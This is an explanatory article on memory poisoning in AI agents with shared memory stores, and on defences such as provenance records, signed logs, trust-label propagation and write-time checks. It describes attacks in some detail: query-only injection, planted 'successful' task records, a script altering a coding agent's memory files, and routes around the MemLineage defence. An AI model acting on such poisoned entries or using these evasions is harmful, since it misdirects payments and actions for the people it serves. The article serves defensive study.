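# Keeping Shared Agent Memory Free of Poisoned Content: Provenance, Checks and Containment

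## What shared memory stores are and how harmful content enters them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model calls tools, such as a web browser or a database, and reads the results before choosing its next step. The model retains nothing between sessions, so developers give the agent a memory outside the model, where it saves facts, summaries, plans and lessons to read later. A shared memory store is a memory that multiple agents, or multiple sessions of the same agent, can read from and write to. Each saved item is called an entry.

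Shared memory stores are useful because an agent that has a customer's preferences or a codebase's conventions on file doesn't have to work them out again. But a store also lets one bad entry do damage repeatedly. Poisoning means placing false or harmful content in a store so that it changes what later readers do. Those readers may be other agents, working for other people, that read the content weeks after it was added.

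Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Always-On Agents*, a survey that draws on 435 works, why saved memory undermines the usual argument that an agent is safe. If an agent forgets everything between tasks, its designer can consider each task separately and conclude that the agent is well behaved because the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised. Once saved material can shape the next task, a clean prompt is no longer enough to support that conclusion. They also found that researchers have worked more on accumulating and retrieving saved material than on governing or undoing it.

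### The life of an entry

A company might use three agents to pay its suppliers. Agent A reads incoming documents. One document contains false bank details for a supplier, and A saves them in the shared memory store. Agent B, which maintains the supplier files, reads A's entry and writes a short summary. Agent C prepares payments. When the supplier's next invoice is due, C retrieves B's summary and drafts a transfer to the wrong account.

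The false details go through four stages here: writing, storage, retrieval and action. Writing can happen with or without an order to write. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a systematic study of poisoning, distinguish four channels:

- A user, or a text that the agent is reading, tells the agent outright to save something.
- The system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives an agent) tells it to save whatever seems relevant.
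- The software condenses the session's history into memory when the model's working text grows too long or the session ends, a step that engineers call compaction.
- The agent turns a task it has just finished into a reusable procedure.

An outright order specifies the exact content of the entry, but in the other channels the model selects what to keep. Agent A can save the bank details without such an order because its standing instruction to keep useful facts about suppliers already covers them.

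After an agent writes an entry, software may index it, merge it with similar entries, condense it or drop it. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a poisoned entry may come up more readily in later searches and look more authoritative if the system distils it into a general lesson. B's summary is a derived entry, one that an agent wrote after reading other entries or sources. It gives the bank details under B's name, so unless the store keeps a link back to the document, C cannot tell that they came from outside the company. This loss of origin is called trust laundering.

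A store typically retrieves the few entries closest to the query in wording or meaning, whether or not they are true. The model then reads those entries together with its task and plans from both. Lin and colleagues cite work in which a retrieved entry overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent called, in what order and with what arguments. Their account of an entry's lifecycle includes two further phases, sharing between agents and removal.

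### Kinds of store

Fact stores hold statements about a user or the world, such as preferences, policies or account details. Many are vector stores, which convert each entry into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the store answers a query by returning the entries whose embeddings are closest to the query's. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes MemoryBank, a memory for personalised conversation, as working this way. MemoryBank also lets memories fade on a curve modelled on human forgetting.

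In a message pool, agents post their work and other agents read what they need. MetaGPT, a framework in which several agents divide up a software project, has such a pool.

A library of past task records holds earlier requests and the steps the agent took. When a similar request arrives, the software gives the model a few of these records as worked examples, and the model imitates them. MetaGPT's data-analysis agent, DataInterpreter, adds a record to its library after a task that counts as successful, and later runs use that record.

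Some memory stores hold reusable procedures. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, writes "skills", sequences of steps that it loads and follows whenever a task matches. Dash and colleagues consider these a higher-impact target than facts, because a procedure directs what the agent does while a fact only informs it. Hermes also revises its skills as it uses them and counts steps that ran without error as validated, so a harmful step can become more entrenched with each use. In the payment example, a false fact misdirects one supplier's money, but a poisoned procedure for handling changes of bank details could affect every supplier.

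### What persistence and sharing add to prompt injection

Prompt injection, which is better known than memory poisoning, places text where a model will read it and follow it as an instruction. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, explains that the effect of a prompt injection typically ends with the conversation, whereas poisoning targets what the assistant may remember afterwards. Poisoning therefore needs only one successful write, while an injected prompt has to be in front of the model each time it is to work.

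The attack and the harm can therefore occur in different sessions, and a monitor or test limited to one session at a time never examines both together. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tested agents with content that arrived in one interaction and took effect in a later, unrelated one. It reports that leading agents remained vulnerable to this even where attacks within a single interaction seldom succeeded, so a good score against prompt injection is weak evidence that a memory store is safe.

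Poisoned content also does not have to look like an instruction. For example, "This supplier has changed banks" is an ordinary business statement, so a filter that searches for commands would not flag it.

Sharing memory lets content reach more agents. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) distinguishes the links over which agents send each other messages from what it calls memory links, the dependencies that arise when one component stores something and another retrieves it. An agent can write an item that the system later promotes to shared memory, and a second agent can then retrieve it without ever having received a message from the first. Content can keep spreading from agent to agent along this path, which a diagram of who messages whom will miss.

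A shared store also links agents with very different powers. Agent A cannot pay anyone, so its operator might reasonably treat it as low risk, but the store connects it to agent C, which prepares payments.

### Entry through users' questions

An attacker with only an ordinary user's access can poison a shared memory store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack on agents that keep records of all users' past queries in one memory bank. The attacker cannot edit the bank or alter other users' queries, but can ask ordinary questions with added text that leads the agent to make a false connection, such as between one patient's identifier and another patient's data. The agent includes the connection in its reasoning, which the software saves as a record. Over several rounds, the attacker shortens the added text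 until the bank holds records that pair a normal-looking question with false reasoning. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves those records as examples and repeats the false connection.

Dong and colleagues tested this on three agents and four datasets, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries left the intended record in the memory bank, and 76.8% of later test queries triggered the false reasoning. The 76.8% average spans results from 57.0% on one set of hospital records to 98.9% on a shopping task. These are early results on models that developers have long since replaced. The conditions also favored the attacker, because the banks started empty or with four harmless records, and two of the three agents saved every record regardless of quality.

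Ordinary traffic can dilute the attack. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on the hospital dataset where the attack did worst. But it stayed above 80% on a second hospital dataset and on the shopping task, so ordinary traffic is not a reliable defense. Other researchers have since re-tested MINJA.

### Entry through documents and tools

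Agents also read web pages, emails, files and tool output, and anyone who can place text there may be able to influence what an agent saves. The false bank details entered this way.

Srivastava and He's MemoryGraft attack targets libraries of past task records. It exploits agents' tendency to imitate methods recorded as successful. The attacker supplies a document that looks like normal project documentation. When the agent processes it, the agent adds false records of "successful" tasks to its library, and these records contain unsafe methods, such as skipping a validation step. The agent retrieves the records when it later gets a similar task, so the attacker needs no trigger phrase or further contact.

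They tested DataInterpreter, running on GPT-4o, with a library of 110 records, 10 of them poisoned. Over 12 ordinary queries the agent retrieved 48 records, and 23 of those (47.9%) were poisoned, about five times their share of the library. This was partly because the agent searched separately by wording and by meaning, then kept the results of both, so a poisoned record had to rank well in only one search.

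This result is also early. Srivastava and He counted the records retrieved from the library but did not measure how often the agent acted on them. They wrote the records and the 12 queries themselves, and the attack relies on the agent running code it finds in documentation.

MemoryTrap, a weakness that researchers at the network company Cisco found in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, shows that harmful content can enter the memory of a real product. In Cisco's account, a developer asks Claude Code to set up a code repository from an untrusted source and approves the agent's offer to install the packages that the repository needs. A script that runs during installation then alters the agent's memory files and settings. The version that Cisco tested loaded the opening part of the memory files into the system prompt, where the model treated it as standing instructions. The change persisted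 across new sessions, other projects and restarts of the machine. Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction, which the agent followed at every prompt. In a second test, the poisoned agent advised keeping a secret access key in the source code and gave no warning.

Cisco reported the problem to Anthropic, and version 2.1.50 of Claude Code removed user memories from the system prompt. Anthropic also said that it fully trusts the machine's user, and therefore any script running as that user, and that users are responsible for vetting what they install. This position has some merit, because code that runs with a developer's permissions can do plenty of harm without touching a memory file. But storing the harmful content in memory files made it last longer and gave it an authority that the repository itself would not have had, though the fix reduces that authority.

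Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, names the finding in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by the software-security organisation OWASP, and links it to the category "Memory & Context Poisoning" in OWASP's list of agent risks. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, an interview from April 2026, he warned that one poisoned item could also reach other users' chats and background agents. This is his assessment; Cisco's published demonstration stayed on one user's machine. Kasabji told IT Pro that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations come from security researchers.

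### Entry through other agents

A malicious agent inside a group can poison the other agents through their shared memory. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) examines a group of three agents, one of them malicious, that solve each task in two rounds of debate. When the group succeeds, the system saves the record of the collaboration in shared memory. Before a later debate, it gives every agent the three most similar records. The malicious agent can therefore plant harmful content during successful tasks and draw on it in a later one.

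A record of a successful task can still carry poison, so saving only successes doesn't reliably keep harmful content out of memory. MINJA's results are consistent with this. Its attack had the highest success rate on the shopping agent, the only one of the three agents that saved only records a user had found satisfactory. For the attack queries, the attacker was the user making that judgment.

Agents that no one has compromised can also spread poisoned content. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a case much like the payment example, in which agent A reads poisoned input one week and stores it in memory that the agents share. The content later affects agent C when C uses it.

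### Harmful entries without an attacker

Some entries cause harm by mistake. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study cases where an agent misapplies one user's valid information to another user because both depend on the same stored state. The payment agents could make this mistake with a genuine account number if the supplier uses it for one branch and the agents put it on other branches' invoices.

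An agent can also change content as it writes it down. Lin and colleagues report an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agent relied on the claim less.

A biased evaluator may also bring harmful content into a store, though the evidence for this is thinner. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) had an evaluator that favoured long answers pick the best of four candidate answers to each task, and stored the chosen answers for a second agent to use. Liu then compared the distribution of that agent's scores with the distribution for the same agent working from an unbiased store, using a distance that is zero when the two coincide. With an older DeepSeek model the distance was 13.18, or 2.03 if a model had first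 merged and summarised the entries. With a newer DeepSeek model and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was zero. A preference for answers that cite authorities did not carry over in any of 15 controlled runs. The effect therefore appeared only in one superseded model, in a small study by one independent researcher. That is too little evidence to assume that current agents pick up an evaluator's bias from a store in this way, but anyone who runs a library of "successful" records should still know what its evaluator rewards.

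### Eager writing and retrieval

How much harmful content enters an agent's memory, and how much it affects later responses, seems to depend heavily on how readily the agent saves and recalls information. Dash and colleagues compared two agents with long-term memory, Hermes and OpenClaw, on 3,240 test cases. In each, they hid harmful content in material the agent handled during a task, inspected the memory afterwards, and then opened a new session with a related request to see whether the entry changed the agent's response. Their measure of attack success counts only whether the content was written to memory, so the table shows the two steps separately. The second step covers only cases in which the write succeeded.

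| Measure, from Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content reached memory, average of all attack types | 34.25% | 66.67% |
| The entry then influenced a later session, average | 17.40% | 64.70% |
| A plausible false fact, with no command in it, reached memory | 8.33% | 64.50% |
| The false fact then influenced a later session | 5.93% | 42.12% |

Multiplying the success rates of the two steps for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43 in 100 attempts on Hermes and about 5 in 100 on OpenClaw. For the false fact, the type closest to the payment example, the rate was roughly 27 in 100 on Hermes and fewer than 1 in 100 on OpenClaw.

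Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in design. Hermes has a looser instruction about what to keep than OpenClaw, and it condenses its history into memory sooner. It also loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is present whether or not the task calls for it. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Free saving and automatic recall also help an agent with long tasks, so restricting them would make it worse at those tasks.

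The two products differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences matters most. The researchers tested both products on only one model, GPT-OSS-120B. For email, Slack and web browsing, they gave the agent the harmful content as a labelled block of outside data instead of letting it arrive through a tool. They also excluded stores that several users share, so the rates for a company-wide supplier file could be higher or lower than those they measured.

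## Recording where each entry came from and keeping the record through summaries

In the payment example, agent C could not tell that the bank details in agent B's summary came from an outside document. A store can avoid this by recording each entry's origin, called its provenance. Software can do this fairly easily when an entry comes straight from a user or a document, but it is hard when a model wrote the entry after reading a dozen others, some reliable and some not. The systems below differ mainly in how they handle such entries.

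### What goes in the record

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV-DM, a general data model for provenance, in 2013. It describes the history of a piece of data in terms of entities, activities and agents. Here the supplier document, A's entry and B's summary are entities, reading and summarising are activities, and A and B are the agents responsible. Standard relations record that B's summarising used A's entry and generated the summary, and that the summary derives from the entry. Lin and colleagues point to PROV as a ready-made format for this kind of history. They also set the demanding target that an authorised auditor should be able to follow any entry back through every summary and merge to the original write.

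Some links in such a history are more reliable than others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do and sorts the links by how they arise. The software that runs an agent can log which entries it loaded into the prompt and which entry the agent then wrote. A person or another model has to judge afterwards whether a loaded entry influenced the new one. Links the agent itself declares are the least reliable, because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on one it never mentions.

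*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) proposes a record that can hold both the logged links and the judgements. The table shows its main fields, filled in for the payment example. The right-hand column shows how B's summary would look in a store that signs entries but records no links between them.

| Field | A's entry with the bank details | B's summary, in a store without links |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Agent A | Agent B |
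| Source hash | Fingerprint of the supplier document | Fingerprint of A's entry |
| Context hash | Fingerprint of A's whole prompt | Fingerprint of B's whole prompt |
| Time | 3 March, 09:14 | 9 March, 17:30 |
| Trust label | External | Trusted |
| Parent entries | The document, link weight 1.0 | None |
| Signature | Made with A's key | Made with B's key |

A hash is a short value computed from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different hash. Someone who still has the supplier document can use the source hash to confirm that A read exactly that file, but the hash does not show who sent the file. If someone saved the prompt, the context hash can be used in the same way to confirm what else was in the agent's context.

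The platform, not the model, should fill in the fields that affect trust. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the platform takes the source from the channel through which the text arrived, and a user's confirmation from an actual event in the interface. The words "confirmed by the user" in A's entry have no effect. A missing source counts as unknown, the lowest level on the paper's scale. This only works if the platform can identify the writer, which is the storage service's job.

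### What signatures and logs prove

Each writer in Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, signs records with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if a single character of the record has changed or if a different key made the signature. The signature covers the record's content, trust label and parent list, so if an attacker changes "external" to "trusted", the check fails and MemLineage drops the record before it reaches the agent.

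A signature on one entry cannot show that someone has deleted another, so MemLineage uses a Merkle log, the structure behind the public logs of website certificates. The software hashes each entry's identifier and signature, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. Altering or removing an old item changes the root, so anyone who kept an earlier root can detect the change. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of 256 entries takes only eight hashes, rather than the whole log. To delete an entry, the software adds a marker that names the entry and gives the reason, and leaves the original hash in place.

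MemLineage anchors the log's root on the machine that runs the agent, which makes the log less useful if that is the only copy. An intruder in control of that machine could presumably rebuild the log and the root together. Ouyang and Hou exclude such an intruder from their threat model, but an auditor may not want to. Wang and colleagues observe that the person who reads an audit trail is often not the party that produced it, and the tracing systems they reviewed have no reported protection against later edits. Having someone else hold a copy of the root would be an easy improvement.

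Signing and verifying entries takes little time compared with a call to a language model, which takes hundreds of milliseconds or more. On one processor core, Ouyang and Hou measured about 0.2 milliseconds to write an entry, including signing and logging, and less than 0.1 milliseconds to verify one.

All of this works on A's entry, even though the bank details are false. The signature proves that A wrote the entry and that nobody has changed it since, but A wrote it after reading a forged document.

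### How a summary hides an untrusted origin

B's summary also passes every check, because B is a registered writer, its signature verifies, and the log contains the entry. But the parent field is empty and the trust label now describes B, so trust laundering succeeds without the attacker forging or tampering with any record.

Xu and colleagues measured how often models lose track of a source when writing memories. They had six open models write memories from agent tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office software, using a prompt that asked for helpful notes but did not ask the models to keep track of sources. In 95.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, the memory presented outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or a confirmation. In one example, a web page advised resuming a certain workflow, and the memory recorded it as the user's workflow. The models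 were small (14 billion parameters at most) and are now old, and a better prompt would probably lower the rate. Even so, rates this high suggest that ordinary summarising tends to lose the source when the prompt doesn't ask the model to keep it.

Having the model mention its sources in the text is unreliable, because the next summary may drop the mention and an attacker can write a false one. Xu and colleagues tried filtering memories by textual cues to their origin, but this failed because the summarising model had already removed those cues.

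*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes two more ways to disguise where an entry came from. A trusted tool can return text that an attacker wrote. If agent A looks up the supplier in the company's ticket system and the fraudster has opened a ticket containing the false account number, the number arrives from an internal tool. An attacker can also send several documents with the same number, so that the store seems to hold independent confirmations of it.

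### How MemLineage carries the label forward

MemLineage starts by classifying sources as trusted, semi-trusted or external. The user's own prompts are trusted, as are entries the user has explicitly authorised. Web pages, third-party documents and messages from agents on systems outside the operator's control are external. Ouyang and Hou call results from audited or sandboxed tools semi-trusted, because an authentic tool can still return an attacker's text.

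The software then uses four numbers, where a higher number means less safe: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted entries, 2 for derived from untrusted entries and 3 for external. The scale has no number for semi-trusted sources, so whoever installs the system has to decide where tool results belong, and that decision would determine whether the fraudster's ticket gets through.

Whenever an agent writes an entry, MemLineage links it to the entries that were in the prompt at the time. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much the older entry contributed to the new one. Taken together, the links form a graph of which entry came from which. The new entry gets its label from this rule:

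trust(new entry) = the highest trust number among the parents whose link weight is greater than τ

Here τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. Suppose B's summary draws on A's entry, which has the number 3, with a weight of 0.9, and on the supplier's address from the company's own files, which has the number 0, with a weight of 0.8. At any threshold below 0.9, the summary gets a 3. Ouyang and Hou prove that if every link on a path from an untrusted entry exceeds the threshold, the entry at the end of the path is untrusted too, however long the path is. The proof is a short induction. What it cannot supply is the condition, that every weight along the way came out high enough, and for this they offer three methods of estimating weights:

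- The coarse method gives a weight of 1 to every entry that the software retrieved, or that appeared in a tool's output, before the write. It misses nothing that the software observed, but it also counts entries that the model ignored.
- A second model can read the new entry and its possible parents and score how much each one contributed. This costs an extra model call per write. The judge also has to read text that an attacker may have written, including instructions to give a low score.
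- For a model whose internals are open to inspection, the software can add up the attention (the weights with which the model draws on earlier text) that runs from the new entry to each parent. Most commercial models do not allow this.

To make the judge harder to manipulate, Ouyang and Hou pass it the candidate entries as quoted data, cut each one to 2,000 bytes and limit the list to 20. They also have the software record a low weight when the judge's connection fails, and describe this as the safe choice. It is safe only if the threshold is below that weight, because otherwise a network error removes the untrusted label.

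### Losing the label at the fifth link

Suppose the false bank details spread beyond B's summary. A quarterly digest draws on the summary, a list of payment defaults draws on the digest, and a payment template draws on the list. The template is then five links from the supplier document.

In Ouyang and Hou's example, the judge gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 70% of the previous link's weight, so link K has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1). The table shows whether the external label reaches each entry at three thresholds.

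| Link | New entry | Weight | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.30 | τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's entry | 0.90 | kept | kept | kept |
| 2 | B's summary | 0.63 | kept | kept | kept |
| 3 | Quarterly digest | 0.44 | kept | kept | lost |
| 4 | Payment defaults | 0.31 | kept | kept | lost |
| 5 | Payment template | 0.22 | kept | lost | lost |

At a threshold of 0.30, the label barely survives the fourth link and disappears at the fifth. The more serious problem is that, with no parent above the threshold, the rule has nothing to take a maximum over, and MemLineage then returns "trusted". The template therefore carries the same label as the user's instructions, although its account number came from a forged document. Ouyang and Hou say that an operator can change this default to "derived from untrusted", but that doing so causes more false alarms.

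A higher threshold is less strict because fewer parents count. An operator who measured only the first link would find that any threshold below 0.9 works and would choose one that fails a few summaries later. For chains of five links, Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of 0.10 or less. This only postpones the problem, because on the same schedule the eighth link has a weight of about 0.07.

Ouyang and Hou call the schedule realistic, but they assumed the numbers and wrote them into a script rather than measuring them on a real judge. Each weight describes a single step, and a summary of a summary may depend on its parent as heavily as the first summary did, so the weights might not decay. They could also fall faster than the schedule assumes if later entries mix in many other sources.

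### What the tests of MemLineage show

The main tests ran on a deterministic harness, a program that runs fixed sequences of writes, searches and tool calls without a language model. Ouyang and Hou scripted three attacks. In the first, an outsider inserts entries without a registered key, and a trigger phrase later retrieves them. In the second, modelled on MemoryGraft, the poisoned record is stored under the agent's own key. In the third, which resembles the payment example, the attacker plants raw material in an outside source, and the agent turns it into the harmful entry by summarising it.

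| Protection | Entry inserted without a registered key | Entry saved under the agent's key | Entry produced by the agent's own summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | attack succeeds | attack succeeds | attack succeeds |
| Signatures and log only | blocked | attack succeeds | attack succeeds |
| MemLineage | blocked | blocked | blocked |

Each cell is one predetermined outcome, so the table confirms the logic of the design but doesn't measure a success rate. MemLineage also let through all four harmless workflows in the script. But these tests used the coarse method, which counts every parent fully. The judge was only a script that returned preset weights, and Ouyang and Hou left the attention method for later work. The results therefore support keeping links between entries but are very little evidence of whether anyone can estimate the weights well.

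A smaller experiment used real models. In one session the model summarised an outside vendor's document into memory, and in the next it received only the summary. Without protection, GPT-5.3-Codex made the unwanted tool call in 5 of 20 trials (25%) and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10 (20%). With MemLineage, neither model made the call, though with so few trials the true rate for GPT-5.3-Codex could still be as high as 16%. GPT-5.2 never made the call, with or without protection.

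The attacks in these tests did not adapt to the defense. Ouyang and Hou also looked for ways around it and found three that work at ordinary settings. An agent can write an entry without recording any parent. An attacker can dilute an untrusted parent among trusted ones. At a threshold of 0.30, an untrusted parent with a weight of 0.20 got through, but one with a weight of 0.50 did not. Finally, a long enough chain loses the label, as described above. Stricter settings blocked all three in the harness, but one of them refuses any sensitive use of an entry with no recorded parent, and it also blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had saved directly.

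No setting can recover a parent that the software never observed, and this may happen more often than one would expect. By default, MemLineage takes the candidate parents from the agent's most recent search. If agent B reads A's entry, searches for the supplier's address and then writes its summary, the list of candidates would seem to include the address but not A's entry, even though both are still in B's prompt.

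### Biba's low-water mark

An older rule uses no weights. Kenneth Biba set out a model of integrity at the MITRE Corporation in 1977 to stop unreliable data from contaminating reliable data. Under its low-water-mark policy, every subject (a running program) and every object (such as a file) has an integrity level. *Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control for Protecting OS from Network Attacks* (2016) states the conditions formally. When subject s reads object o, the subject's level, i(s), becomes the lower of i(s) and the object's level, i(o). When s writes to o, i(o) becomes the lower of the two. A program may start another program only if the other's level is no higher than its own.

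Agent A starts at a high level and drops to a low one when it reads the supplier document, so the entry it writes is low. Agent B drops when it reads that entry, so the summary it writes is low too. Any further summaries also stay low, however a judge rates them, so an attacker can't get around the label by pushing a score below a threshold.

The drawback is that an agent that reads a low-trust entry becomes low-trust too. After B has read one external item, everything else it writes is also marked low-trust, including files on suppliers unrelated to the forged document. Starting a new session of B for each supplier would limit this, provided no text carries over from the old session.

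Several agent systems apply the same idea. *ClawMMU* (2026) gives each derived entry the lowest authority among its inputs, and only the owner may raise it. It also identifies two difficulties that earlier systems of this kind did not face: an untrusted model produces the derived data, and restoring a checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent's state) can bring back old data. For example, if someone lowered an entry's authority last week, restoring an earlier checkpoint could raise it again.

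*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) labels a model's response with the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions in its input, but notes that this may be overly conservative. It mentions an alternative from other researchers, which is to find the messages that influence the response and regenerate it from only those. The new response can carry a milder label because the model never saw the other messages. This seems sounder than estimating a weight afterwards, although an attacker might still influence which messages are selected. If A's entry were left out, B's summary could not keep the false account number, because B cannot write that number without A's entry in the prompt.

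### Origin-bound authority

Louck argues that trust in an entry should never depend on anything an attacker can change, including the text and the links between entries. In Louck's system, a monitor outside the model assigns each entry an origin when it is written, based on the channel it came through. An entry from an untrusted source can inform the agent but cannot justify a payment or a change of settings, and the same limit applies to anything derived from it. The limit lifts only if at least two independent trusted parties, such as an internal register and the bank, confirm the value, or if the user approves that specific action.

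A tool's output likewise takes the least trusted label among the inputs to the call, and counts as trusted only if the tool is also on an approved list. Untrusted text therefore stays untrusted when a tool merely repeats it. The rule would miss the fraudster's ticket if the ticket system were on the list, because A's query was innocent and the bad text was already in the system. An operator therefore has to leave any tool that stores text from outsiders off the list.

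Louck modeled writing, retrieval and action in TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and steps, and had a program check every state the model can reach. The program checked whether an untrusted entry could cause a consequential action without independent confirmation or fresh approval by the user. When the decision depended on text or on links derived from text, the program found an attack in which an entry is written, paraphrased and then acted on. It also found an attack when origins were not assigned at writing. With origin-bound authority, it found none in 3,270 states.

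These results depend on several assumptions:

- The monitor labels every origin correctly, which requires authenticated channels. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, its output goes in as trusted.
- The model is small, with three entries, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations. Louck extends the result with a further machine check, that no single step can break the property from any state that satisfies it, but argues by hand that this holds for stores of any size.
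- Those who confirm a value really are independent. When Louck let an attacker compromise two independent parties, 67% of attacks succeeded.
- Paraphrasing changes an entry's text and links and leaves its origin alone.

The last one is the most relevant to agent B. In the model, a paraphrased entry stays where it was, with its origin attached. A real agent writes a new entry, so the system has to work out which older entries went into it. MemLineage tries to estimate this, but the proof assumes it is already known. Louck acknowledges part of the problem, noting that outside the controlled benchmark the monitor needs a way to trace which retrieved value the agent used, and that it could miss an account number the model pieces together from several fragments in its prompt.

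This also affects how to read Louck's comparison of defenses on eight commercial and open models. Laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time without protection, 47% with a lineage defense in the style of MemLineage, and 0% with origin-bound authority. But the test gave the monitor each entry's true origin and was set up so that laundering broke the lineage defense's links, which partly explains the gap between 47% and zero. Louck also designed the winning system, the benchmark and the tested versions of the competing defenses.

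A test with Mem0, a memory product that uses a model to extract and rewrite facts, is better evidence for the central idea. The origins stayed attached while Mem0 rewrote the content because the monitor kept them in its own record instead of reading them back from the text. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 episodes without the monitor and in none with it, while 95 of 96 legitimate actions went through in both cases. The test covered only two attack scenarios and two legitimate ones, but it shows that a store can rewrite an entry quite freely without losing its origin if the origin is kept separate from the text being rewritten.

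### How much of the store ends up untrusted

If an entry inherits the label of its least trusted source, an entry with many sources will nearly always be labeled untrusted. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) gives the formula for a related problem, deleting everything derived from a deleted message, and the same formula applies here. If a share p of all sources is untrusted and an entry draws on f sources at random, the chance that all of them are trusted is (1 − p)^f.

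If 1% of sources are untrusted, a summary of four messages has a 4% chance of being marked as untrusted, and a summary that draws on 130 sources has a 73% chance. Both cases are realistic. *Forget the Lineage* finds that an entry draws on about four sources when the model writes from four messages at a time, and on hundreds when it summarises whole sessions and also reads its older summaries. Lin and colleagues report that deleting 1% of messages from ten long conversations removed 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it worked in four-message windows. A strict lineage rule would mark the same entries as untrusted if the deleted messages were the untrusted ones.

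Once three quarters of a store's entries carry a warning, the warning no longer helps in choosing between them. If agents can't act on most entries, their operator will be tempted to switch off the rule that blocks them. Ouyang and Hou scripted 13 legitimate actions in which trusted and untrusted material appeared in the same prompt. A rule that blocked action whenever anything untrusted was present stopped all 13. A rule that checked the origin of each value, such as the recipient of a payment, allowed nine.

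Loosening the rule brings back the original failure. Louck tested two policies for a lineage defense that cannot tell where an entry came from. When the defense allowed such entries, 78% of attacks by summary succeeded. When it refused them, none did, but it also refused every legitimate action whose history was unclear. Attacks through a trusted tool succeeded 74% of the time under both policies. *Forget the Lineage* describes a similar tradeoff when operators count only the sources that seem to have mattered. They can keep more of the store, but they should not claim to have erased everything derived from a message.

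The best solution seems to be to give each entry fewer sources, as *Forget the Lineage* recommends. This need not make the memory worse. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, question-answering scores before any deletion were 31.8 with four-message windows and 27.8 with whole-session summaries. Short windows also make it practical to count everything in the writer's prompt as a parent, which software can log without any judgement. Estimated weights could then help an investigator decide which parents to look at first, but they would not be used to clear a label.

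Labelling individual claims helps too. Xu and colleagues give each claim in a memory no more authority than its least trusted supporting source. In B's summary, the supplier's address could stay trusted while the account number next to it is labelled external. The software matches claims to sources using explicit references where they exist, and otherwise by comparing values such as account numbers and web addresses. If several sources might match, it assumes the least trusted one.

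A store also needs a legitimate way to raise an entry's trust label, or the share of untrusted entries can only grow. Xu and colleagues allow this when the platform records a confirmation for one user, one target, one class of risk and one scope, which may include an expiry date or a maximum amount. For example, an employee could confirm the supplier's new account number by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. This would clear that account number only for payments to that supplier, and everything else from the same document would stay marked as external.

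## Checking entries before they are stored

A trust label records where an entry came from. A write-time check uses that label, the entry's text and the store's existing contents to determine whether to accept the entry. Only later checks can also use the query that retrieves the entry and the other entries retrieved with it.

Two recent evaluations describe their checks in enough detail to work through by hand. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of poisoned memories and tested a dozen defenses on it. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) designed a policy for what an office assistant may save from emails and calendar invitations.

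### Comparing a new entry with existing ones

A consistency check looks for new entries that contradict or overwrite something the store already trusts. The version that Gao and colleagues tested needs no language model. It compares the new entry with each trusted entry and computes

risk = 0.45 × word overlap + 0.35 × mismatch + 0.20 × update wording

Mismatch is high when the two entries give different values for something like an email address or a web domain. Update wording is high when the new entry contains words such as "replace" or "switch". All three terms run from 0 to 1, and the check rejects the new entry if its risk against any trusted entry exceeds 0.58.

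Suppose the store holds the supplier's real account number, and the check compares account numbers as values. Agent A's entry with the false number shares 60% of its words with the trusted entry, gives a different number and mentions a switch of banks. It scores 0.27 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.82, so the check rejects it. Leaving out the mention of a switch only lowers the score to 0.62.

The check protects only subjects on which the store already has correct information. If the store has nothing on this supplier, the word overlap is close to zero and the other two terms add up to at most 0.55, so the false number is stored. An entry recording a real change of bank also scores 0.82. A filter that discards near-duplicates can block corrections for much the same reason.

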